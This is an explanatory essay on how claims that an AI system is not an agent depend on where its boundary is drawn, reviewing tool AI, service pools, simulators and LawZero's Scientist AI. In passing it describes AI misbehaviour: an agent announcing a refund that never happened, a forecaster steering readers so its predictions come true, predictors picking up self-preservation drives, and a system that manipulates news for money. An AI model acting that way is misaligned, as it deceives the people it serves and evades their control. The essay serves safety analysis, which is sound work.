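# Claims that an AI system is not an agent, and how they depend on where the system's boundary is drawn

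## What is being denied when someone says an AI is not an agent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is, roughly, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them as circumstances change. Much of today's AI is built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of writing to take in text and produce more of it. Some people describe such a model as a tool, a predictor or a component, and conclude that it is not an agent. Others consider a product that runs on the same model to be an agent because it books flights, edits code or pays out money. Both can be right, because they are talking about different things. A statement that an AI is not an agent (a non-agency claim) has a clear meaning only when the speaker specifies the boundary, which separates the parts that belong to the AI from those that belong to its environment.

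A customer asks on an online shoe shop's website whether they can return a pair they bought five weeks ago. A language model receives the question together with the shop's returns policy, produces a paragraph of advice, and stops. No money is transferred, and if the advice is wrong, the model never receives any sign of the error.

Now the shop's programmers use the model from the website box, with its parameters unchanged, to handle the support mailbox. They write a program that passes each new email to the model, along with a list of operations the model may request: look up an order, issue a refund or send a reply. The model's first output requests a lookup. The program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The next output requests a refund of 80 euros, but the payment service returns an error because the customer's card has expired. The program feeds the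 error back to the model, whose next output requests an email asking for new card details. The loop ends when an output contains no request.

Real products look much like this. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, and its sample code includes an operation that starts a refund. OpenAI does not call simple chatbots or single-turn language models agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test of whether a support agent dealing with an unhappy customer verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. The test separately checks whether the refund went through, since a system can announce a refund that never happened.

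### Four boundaries

The narrowest boundary includes only the model, which consists of its parameters (the numbers set by training) and the architecture needed to run them. The returns policy, the prompt and the mailbox are outside it. Drawn this way, the system is a mapping from text to probabilities for the next piece of text.

Widening the boundary to include the scaffold gives the system a loop. A scaffold (many engineers say "harness") is software around a model that feeds it prompts, runs its outputs as actions, stores memory and calls it again. In the shop, the scaffold turns a string of characters from the model into an attempt to pay someone, then tells the model that the card has expired.

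The deployed system is larger still, because it also includes the live password for the payment service, the limit on refund size, the filter for abusive mail and the screen where staff monitor what happens. A copy of the loop running on a programmer's laptop with a dummy payment service may have the same code as the live one, but only the live one can lose the shop money.

The human-AI system comes last, and adds the manager who set the goal of clearing complaints within a day and the clerk who approves large refunds. If the clerk must press a button for every refund, the software only proposes refunds, and the software and the clerk pay them together.

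Different people control these layers. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, who broadly sets what the model can do; the system deployer, who writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and builds the interface; and the user, who supplies the goal. The US standards agency NIST sorts security measures in nearly the same way in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with categories for controls on the model, controls on the agent system and human oversight. Neither scheme separates the scaffold from the deployed system. The difference is small when a company builds and runs its own software, but larger when a researcher tests a model in one scaffold and a company deploys it in another.

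### A working definition, and its rivals

A workable definition of an agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to what happens. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, and adapt as they pursue specific goals. The model that answers one question is not an agent on this definition. Whether it has a goal is debatable, but it receives no information about what happens after it answers. The mailbox loop does count as an agent, because the expired card changed its next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the loop to distinguish an agent from a mere prompt or workflow.

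The loop itself may be a few dozen lines of simple code, though, while most of the skill in choosing the next step comes from the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, counts only the model and harness together as the agent. The model proposes actions, and the harness executes them and keeps track of the task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a suitable scaffold can in theory turn any language model into an agent, though not always a competent one. A bare model that is not an agent can therefore become one when a programmer writes the loop.

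Usage of the word varies a good deal. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it in AI back to a 1973 paper, and notes that two leading researchers were already warning in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". Bent's own proposal sets three minimum requirements:

- a measurable and lasting effect on the environment;
- goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps;
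- a record of the state of the environment that persists between interactions.

Basic chatbots don't meet Bent's requirements for an agent. A language model with tools is an edge case, and whether it qualifies depends on how it is built. The shop's mailbox loop could fail the last requirement if the scaffold wiped its memory after each email, but it would still be an agent under the working definition above.

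Companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Suppose the shop scripted every step, so that the program always looked up the order, asked the model for a yes or no, and paid if the answer was yes. Anthropic's definition excludes this system because the model directs nothing. OpenAI's one-line definition might include it, although OpenAI's guide also excludes applications in which the model does not control the workflow. Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line and treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. Formal tests of agency replace such wording with mathematics, but their results also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn.

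Some people who deny that an AI is an agent mean that it only mimics agency. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) recounts the view of critics who see these products as an "agentic facade" with no goals apart from the prompt. That denial applies equally to the mailbox loop and the single answer, and adding a scaffold does not refute it. It also has little bearing on whether the shop pays out refunds it should not. Bent separates this question from what a system does by reserving "agency" for the philosophical notion, and Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from consciousness and self-motivation. Redrawing the boundary can overturn the plainer kind of denial, which is about what a system does.

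### Where the model stops

Anyone making a claim about "the model" also needs to say what the model includes. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found about twice as many for AI systems as for AI models, and little agreement on the boundary between the two. They propose their own definitions for neural networks, the kind of AI behind current language models. Under these definitions, an AI model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, which specifies exactly how the parameters are used in computation. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

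To decide which elements of a system belong to the model, Sun and colleagues drew three criteria from the OECD's 2024 description of a model. The element must be a core component that the system needs for inference (producing outputs from inputs), its parameters must change during training, and those parameters must usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these to two criteria, that the element is a component of the system and that it consists of trained parameters. The test gives these results for the shop.

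| Element | In the refund case | Part of the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set in training | Yes | They are the trained parameters |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra parameters, trained on the shop's old emails and attached to the original model | Yes | Trained, and of no use on its own |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to be polite and follow the returns policy | No | Text, not parameters |
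| Retrieval database | Policy documents that the software looks up | No, though it can be part of the system | Data, not parameters |
| Temperature | A setting for how much chance enters the choice of words | No | A setting that can change after deployment |
| Input and output filters | Screens for fraud and abuse | In some cases | A list of rules has no trained parameters; a trained classifier has |

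Architecture does not meet the test as worded, because training does not set it. Sun and colleagues still include it, because the parameters cannot produce anything without it.

The test classifies elements by what they consist of, which is a poor guide to how much they affect behaviour. Training an adapter on a shop's old emails changes the model, even if the replies barely change, whereas rewriting the system prompt to grant a refund to anyone who threatens a bad review does not. The proposal is inconsistent about filters. Its test counts some trained filters as part of the model, but a later passage on EU law counts output filters as part of the system. A rule that Sun and colleagues offer elsewhere may resolve the inconsistency. It treats trained parts as one model when they produce a single inference together and cannot do so apart. A fraud classifier that works by itself would then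 be a second model inside the same system.

Sun and colleagues class an agent as a system because it combines a model with memory, tools and an interface to an environment. They write that the capacity to act "resides in the system, not in the model". If so, "the model is not an agent" is true of every language model, harmless or dangerous, and cannot count as evidence that any particular one is safe. The definition is open to dispute, since a 2024 paper by Sharkey and others, which Sun and colleagues cite, allows a model alone to be a system. Sun and colleagues drew their line between model and system to allocate legal duties, and they would revise or drop it if it stopped matching real differences in control.

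They leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system, a question that is central to the shop example. OpenAI counts tools as one of an agent's three core components, along with the model and the instructions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes them in the system, as part of the harness. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts whatever the agent cannot modify as part of the environment, which would put the payment service outside the system.

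The system can be said to pay the shop's customers only if the refund tool is part of it. Otherwise, the system only sends requests, and something else pays. The boundary also matters for NIST's notice, which covers only agent systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves. A false entry in the shop's order database is an external change only if the database is outside the system. A reasonable compromise is to split the refund tool in two. The code that calls the payment service and the permission to use it belong to the deployed system, since the shop chose to connect them, while the payment company and the customer's bank stay outside.

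### Where people make the claim

In safety arguments, non-agency is a premise. A system that pursues no goals, the reasoning goes, has no motive to deceive its operators or resist being switched off. If the premise is about the bare model and the conclusion is about the mailbox loop, the argument also needs a reason to think that what is true of the model is true of the loop. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in safety testing, where researchers question a model and infer from its answers how an agent built on it will behave. The paper treats this inference as a strong assumption that lacks support, but concedes that its own evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

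Sellers call a product an "agent" to promise that it will save labour, or an "assistant" to promise that the customer stays in charge. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) finds that ambiguous wording is common in product descriptions, some of it too vague to show whether a simple prompt-and-response system would count as an agent. Whether buyers think a system is an agent affects how closely they watch it. A shop owner who believes she has bought a drafting aid will not check the refund account every evening. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over, and hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

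Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Lord Herschell, a British judge, who complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused". In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and calling something an agent can affect who is responsible for the act. The system's boundary matters even where a statute never mentions agents. The EU AI Act gives separate duties to those who provide models and those who provide systems, and Sun and colleagues warn that if the line between the two is blurred, the same duty can fall on two companies or on none. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases,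 the user could have made the purchases himself, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that such a system causes.

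## Why can one system pass and fail the same test for agency?

Before testing whether a system is an agent, a tester has to decide what belongs to the system, what counts as its goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as a response. Two careful testers can decide differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) calls these decisions a reference frame and argues that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Abel and colleagues, nearly all of them researchers at Google DeepMind, write from the standpoint of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

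### Four conditions and the choice behind each

Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and others. To have agency, a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in light of that goal.

The boundary is rarely obvious. A person feeling her way with a stick may treat it as an extension of her arm, and a moment later as an object in her hand. Software allows even more ways to draw the boundary. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns to play video games from the picture on the screen. Engineers usually shrink the picture before it reaches the program's neural network, and the shrinking step can count as part of the player or part of the game. The program plays identically either way, but several quantities that theorists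 use to describe it change. One is the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, because a player that sees the full picture can use details that the small one lacks.

The source of an action is just as hard to pin down. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's wingbeat starts in the bird. To tell such cases apart, a tester needs a causal model, which shows which variables influence which others, and someone has to choose the variables to include.

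Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock on a slope fits the goal of rolling down. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every way of behaving is optimal, so researchers who infer goals from behaviour need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out this empty goal.

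Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. A thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. Its output changes with the temperature but its rule never does, so a tester can call it adaptive or not. The same is true of a language model, whose answers vary with the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) count the model's sensitivity to its prompt as the lowest of three grades of adaptation, but they don't count the thermostat as adaptive at all. A stricter tester, who required the rule or the parameters to change, would call neither adaptive.

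Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't define a reference frame mathematically or formally prove that agency depends on one. Their supporting claims are weaker than their main claim, which covers any measurement of agency. For example, their claim about the source of action is only that two plausible choices of variables sometimes lead to opposite conclusions. Some systems may count as agents under every sensible choice of variables, and humans are the most likely example.

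### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. This swaps the two chances, and a mouse that learns of the change and starts heading left passes the test.

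The full procedure starts with a list of variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The tester changes the rule behind one variable at a time and looks for other variables whose rules shift in response. A further check cuts the choice off from its effects. A genuine decision should then stop responding to the goal, because the mouse's choice can no longer affect whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies agents correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

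The proof takes the list of variables as given, and a different list can give a different result. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the reading is either correct or not. A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading as variables finds that the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. All three results are reasonable given the variables she included.

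The result also depends on whether the boundary includes the process that created the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the thermostat on the wall behaves as before and fails the test. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. For the same reason, a policy that no longer learns generally fails, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues think that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system. None of the four boundaries drawn around the shop's software includes it. The claim "the model is a fixed function" can be true even though training shaped that function to achieve something.

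### A cart and a moving target

Suppose a language model steers a cart along a track of numbered cells that runs from west to east. The cart starts at cell 20 and its target is cell 30. The scaffold sends the model both numbers and prompts it for the next step, and the model outputs the correct direction with probability 0.8.

The model gets a single call wrong one time in five. In a loop, each call moves the cart one cell closer to its target with probability 0.8 and one cell further away with probability 0.2, so the cart gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 cells per call on average. It covers the 10 cells in about 10 ÷ 0.6, or 17, calls. Each new prompt reports where the cart has ended up, so the loop corrects earlier mistakes and the cart always arrives, given enough calls.

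When the cart reaches cell 26, the experimenter moves the target to cell 16, ten cells behind it. The next prompt contains the new cell number. The model now answers "west" four times in five, and the cart reaches the target after about 17 more calls.

In a second trial the experimenter also cuts the feedback, so the scaffold keeps sending the first prompt, which puts the cart at 20 and the target at 30. The model continues to answer "east" four times in five. After 17 calls the cart is near cell 36, about 20 cells from its target. The model's parameters have not changed, and it still answers the prompt it receives correctly 80% of the time.

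A third trial is closer to what Kenton and colleagues intend. The experimenter restores the feedback but swaps the motor's wires, so that "east" drives the cart west. If each prompt reports only the current position and the target, the model cannot detect the swap, and the cart moves away from its target. If the scaffold adds a log of past answers and the resulting positions, a capable model can detect the reversal and answer "west" to move the cart east.

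| Boundary | Working definition: does it adjust to a moved target? | Kenton and colleagues: does its policy change when the wires are swapped? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, single call | No, it learns nothing of what follows its answer | No, its rule for answering is fixed |
| Model and scaffold, position reported | Yes | No |
| Model and scaffold, with a log of past moves | Yes | Yes, if the model makes use of the log |
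| Model and scaffold, feedback cut | No | No |
| Deployed system, feedback cut, with a safety switch that halts a straying cart | No, it stops but does not turn towards the target | No |
| Human-AI system, feedback cut, with an operator watching the track | Yes, she types in the new target | Yes, she notices and changes the instructions |
| Model with its training process | Yes, over the course of training but not within this run | Yes, training with swapped wires would have produced opposite answers |

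In the second row, the same parts count as an agent under one definition but not under the other. The cart turns round when the target moves, but the model still follows the same rule, which is to name the direction of whatever target the prompt contains. It would go on naming that direction with the motor disconnected. Bent's stricter definition, which requires planning over several steps, would exclude every version of the software, because the model only picks the next step.

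Engineers who build such loops disagree even about the first row. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) states that a raw model is not an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call its model once and take no external action. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) treats a single answer as evidence about the model, and as agent behaviour once the answer is part of an ongoing task.

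*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a real trial of this kind, in which a language model agent made ten attempts at each of 300 random grids, 7 to 15 cells wide and with varying numbers of walls. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest path and ended any attempt that took 1.5 times as many steps, to filter out runs in which the agent was stuck going back and forth. On the cart's track that limit would be 15 calls, and only about 46% of runs would reach the target in time. Two testers who set limits of 15 and 50 calls could disagree about whether the cart is competent at pursuing its target, even if they drew the system's boundary in the same place.

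### Does relative mean arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices behind a frame "arbitrary". If they mean that the system itself does not dictate the choice, their examples support the claim. They would need a further argument to show that no choice is better than another. Speed also depends on the frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but only her speed relative to the ground helps to predict what happens if the train hits a wall.

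Some facts also stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn. Jiang gives an example in which two situations come up equally often, one paying 1 and the other 0. A learning program cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the analyst counts them as two situations, the prediction is wrong in each, and a standard theorem guarantees an average payoff of at least −0.5. If the analyst treats the program's inability to tell them apart as part of the environment, there is only one situation, the prediction is exactly right, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.5. The actual average payoff is 0.5 either way. Similarly, redrawing the boundary can change whether the cart's software counts as an agent, but not how many calls the cart needs.

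Some choices of variables are mistakes. In a common learning design, an "actor" chooses actions using estimates from a "critic" of how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. Since the critic aims only at accurate estimates, an analyst using this diagram would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward, and would be falsely reassured about its safety. A diagram that treats the actor and critic as two agents is accurate, and so is a coarser one that merges them into a single agent.

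One way to rank boundaries is by how well they predict behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is an internal matter of fact, like having a virus, with the view that it is a matter of interpretation, more like having style or talent. His own "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, justified when it predicts what the system will do. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could become the principle for choosing frames, but leave the details to later work.

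In the cart example, suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to each answer and receives a penalty, in bits, that grows with how surprising the answer is. Guessing at random gives her a penalty of 1 bit per answer. While the feedback is on, the forecast "it is heading for the target and errs one time in five" averages about 0.72 bits, both before and after the target moves. Once the experimenter has moved the target and cut the feedback, the same forecast averages about 1.92 bits, much worse than guessing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds a general measure on this idea, scoring a system by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal.

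A narrower description, "it answers the prompt it receives and errs one time in five", takes 0.72 bits in both trials, but the forecaster can use it only if she can read every prompt. If she can't, and wants to predict where the cart will end up, the goal is more useful as long as the feedback works. An engineer debugging the model's answers and a warehouse manager keeping people off the track therefore have good reasons to draw the boundary in different places.

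Prediction also rules out boundaries that nobody has a use for. Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but has no scientific use. The model together with one rail of the track is likewise a well-defined but useless system. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. That would exclude the thermostat, and probably the cart, since one simple rule covers everything either does. The shop's mailbox loop is more likely to qualify, because looking up an order, issuing a refund and asking for new card details have little in common except that they help to settle a complaint.

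Predictive usefulness has limits as a standard for agency. Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on what a system does can mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that goals come at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior is consistent with all three. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Even if they are right, some models could still fit much better than others.

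In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tries to find boundaries from a system's own dynamics, so that nobody has to choose them. He looks for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Both soap bubbles and living things fit this description, and finding such patterns exactly in large systems takes too much computation. Biehl also doesn't define the pursuit of goals, so for now his method cannot replace a human choice about where a language model's loop ends.

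### Agency as a social standing

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant to one another, and sometimes to things, rather than a property of an individual system, as all these tests assume. They argue that this status always involves accountability. An agent in this sense has rights and duties, and others can praise it, blame it or call on it to explain itself. Only one of the six definitions they examine from 1990s AI and robotics research includes any such element. They add that calling a product an agent can help its maker shift blame onto the software.

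On this view, agency depends on how people treat the whole cart, so no boundary around its parts would settle whether it is an agent. California, for example, has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate, and a car's standing can change overnight while its software stays the same. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

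The argument is persuasive about blame, but it does not make the behavioural tests redundant. A worker standing on the track needs to know whether the cart will turn round and come towards her, whether or not anyone would hold it responsible. Predicting the cart's movements, however, does not settle who should pay for her injuries. The relational view's verdict also varies with who is granting the standing and in what setting. Someone who says that an AI is not an agent may well be right, but the claim is incomplete until they say which parts, and if necessary which people, it covers.

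## At which boundary do the arguments for non-agentic AI hold?

Since at least 2012, researchers have proposed very capable AI that is not an agent, so that people could use its knowledge and plans without the danger of it pursuing its own goals. Some proposals draw the system's boundary around a trained model, one draws it around a finished program including its screen, and another draws it around a large collection of programs. Each leaves something outside the boundary, usually a person or software that acts on the output.

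### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans. The institute expected such an AI to be an agent that maximises some quantity, and wanted to work out how to make that quantity match human values. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a safer design, like that of Google Maps.

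Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and lets the user decide. Programmers can choose the tool's version if the calculation can be separated from the second step, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all modern software. The tool has no instruction to bring about a result in the world, so he saw no reason to expect its display to deceive anyone.

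Karnofsky drew his boundary around the "complete software package", which includes the map on the screen but not the driver. His claim therefore covers everything the company ships, not just the model. The driver and the app together pursue a destination and replan when a road is closed, so the human-AI system is an agent under the working definition. Karnofsky's argument still holds as long as the driver sets the destination and can reject the route.

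Researchers at the charity replied that both steps of the tool's program are harder than they sound. A program can't score every possible plan for a difficult problem, so it has to search selectively, and the plan it finds depends on how it searches. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but proving that 20 moves are always enough took about 30 years. A planner that outdoes people at such problems would have to do original research rather than just score a list of routes.

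The program also needs a rule for choosing what to display, because many true things could be said about any plan. Suppose the rule favours forecasts that turn out to be accurate. The owner of the shoe shop asks whether a new sandal will sell, the program answers no, and she cancels the order. No sandals are sold, so the forecast counts as accurate. The program has changed the world through its reader, although its code contains no instruction to execute anything. The reader also cannot always check the answer. A chess program may recommend a pawn move after searching billions of positions, and a player who follows the advice has to trust it.

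The reply shows that removing the "execute" step is not enough, because the rule that selects the output also must not depend on how readers react. It does not show that a tool would deceive people.

Karnofsky's answer to another objection makes the boundary harder to maintain. The objection is that a tool may need new data, and collecting data is a kind of action. He suggested allowing a few safe, predetermined operations and dropping human review of data collection step by step as the process proves reliable. Each dropped review moves a decision from the person to the software and reopens the question of whether the package is still a tool.

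In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) later recalled assuming that AI experts had good reasons to be unconcerned, likely including the tool-agent distinction. He came to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise. This changed his view of the experts, but the distinction itself could still be sound.

### The pressure to remove the human

Karnofsky expected that anyone who released a powerful AI as an agent in order to gain power would be acting from shortsighted greed, and he wanted security measures to stop such people. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that ordinary customers will want agents too, because people would rather be driven somewhere than get good directions.

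Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the software and one for a person's approval. Making the software infinitely fast only halves the total, while also removing the person eliminates the delay. As the software gets better, a firm gains more by removing the person. Gwern finds the same trend in chess played by teams of humans and programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

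The other part is that a system that can choose its actions also learns better. Suppose a program has to find the cut-off on a scale above which a machine part fails. If the tests are chosen at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the scale. If the program can choose each test, it can halve the remaining range every time, and about ten are enough. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

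The commercial argument bears directly on where people will draw the boundary in practice. The argument about learning is weaker, because many of its "actions" never leave the computer, such as a network focusing on one part of a picture. A program that chose its own training examples may only display answers once it is finished. Karnofsky's verdict can hold if the boundary includes only the finished product, but it is less secure if the boundary also includes the training process, as Kenton and colleagues often recommend.

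Gwern also denies any hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Many drivers follow Google Maps, so its routes change the traffic it then has to predict. This feedback alone does not make the app an agent. But if its engineers kept whichever version led to the smoothest traffic, they would be selecting software for its effects on drivers, and a later version might steer people in ways nobody had programmed.

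### A pool of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, draws a much larger boundary. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, that translate, design, prove theorems or drive cars, including some that develop new services. Individual services may well be agents with limited tasks, but he claims that the whole collection need not be an agent.

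Drexler was answering an argument based on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score, called a utility function. Some people concluded from this that a pool of highly capable AI systems would act like a single maximiser. Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are very easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single action cannot be inconsistent with itself. A translation program is a fixed function from one text to another, however much information about the world it contains.

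There is also no standard way to combine several agents' scores into one. Services can work against each other, with one proposing a design and another looking for faults in it. A client who distrusts the first service can turn to its competitor, but an analyst who treats the whole pool as a single entity leaves out that option.

Many goals give an agent reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it later. Drexler adds that a system whose only goal is to translate the current sentence gains nothing from having more computers next year. This is true even of a highly intelligent system, because it can apply any amount of intelligence to a task that ends in a second.

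Drexler's boundary excludes the clients who commission the services and their purposes in combining them. He accepts that people could use services to build any agent, including a single powerful one, and that services might interact to produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He gives the example of a learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

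His argument therefore shows that a pool of services can lack an overall goal, but claiming that a particular pool lacks one requires examining how its services are connected. The shoe shop could buy three services that each finish their task in seconds, one to look up orders, one to draft replies and one to pay refunds, and then join them into the mailbox agent with a short loop.

Drexler also thought that general-purpose agents would offer customers little that services could not, whereas Gwern expected agents to outcompete services. Gwern's forecast has been more accurate on this point. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit working on non-agentic AI, describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost every task people do. Those agents are still assemblies of models, scaffolds and tools, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to a single mind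 that rewrites itself.

### The predictor and its characters

Language models brought a new version of the claim, the "simulators" view. On this view, a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, but the characters in the text it produces may be. Such a model will continue a chess column, a love letter or a swindler's email equally well. The swindler wants money and plans how to get it, but the model has no preference for the swindler over the chess columnist.

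Here the non-agentic part is the trained predictor. The prompt, which selects the character, is outside the predictor, and so is the text produced so far, which carries the character's plan from one step to the next. Deleting the text removes the character but leaves the parameters unchanged. This adds another possible boundary to the four drawn around the shop's software, one that contains the model and its running text but no tools. Gwern considered the danger of goal-directed planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only on prediction, proved good at playing an agent.

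The view offers little reassurance once a scaffold carries out the character's requests. Suppose the shop's prompt casts the model as a ruthless debt collector, and the scaffold sends every message it drafts. Customers would receive threats even if the same parameters could have produced a patient librarian just as readily.

Training can also weaken the claim that the predictor itself is not an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to imitate human writing may well pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then often train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. If this is right, the simulators view may fit a pure predictor but not the model inside a commercial product.

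### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that by September 2026 LawZero also had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Its main project is the Scientist AI. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of acting on the world), and wants the Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two.

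The central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. A step in preparing its data, called contextualization, records who made each claim and when. If a seller writes on a web page that a pill cures baldness, the data records that the seller made this claim on that date. Whether the pill works is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. The Predictor therefore treats the seller's claim as evidence to explain and does not learn to imitate it.

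The second ingredient is a training rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The training signal depends only on the fixed data and the starting assumptions, not on what happens after people read the Predictor's answers. In the sandal example, if trainers rewarded a forecaster whenever sales matched its forecast, it could learn to discourage orders. The Predictor never receives such a reward, so its training does not directly favour forecasts that make themselves true. This answers much of the reply to Karnofsky, which concerned how a tool selects what to display.

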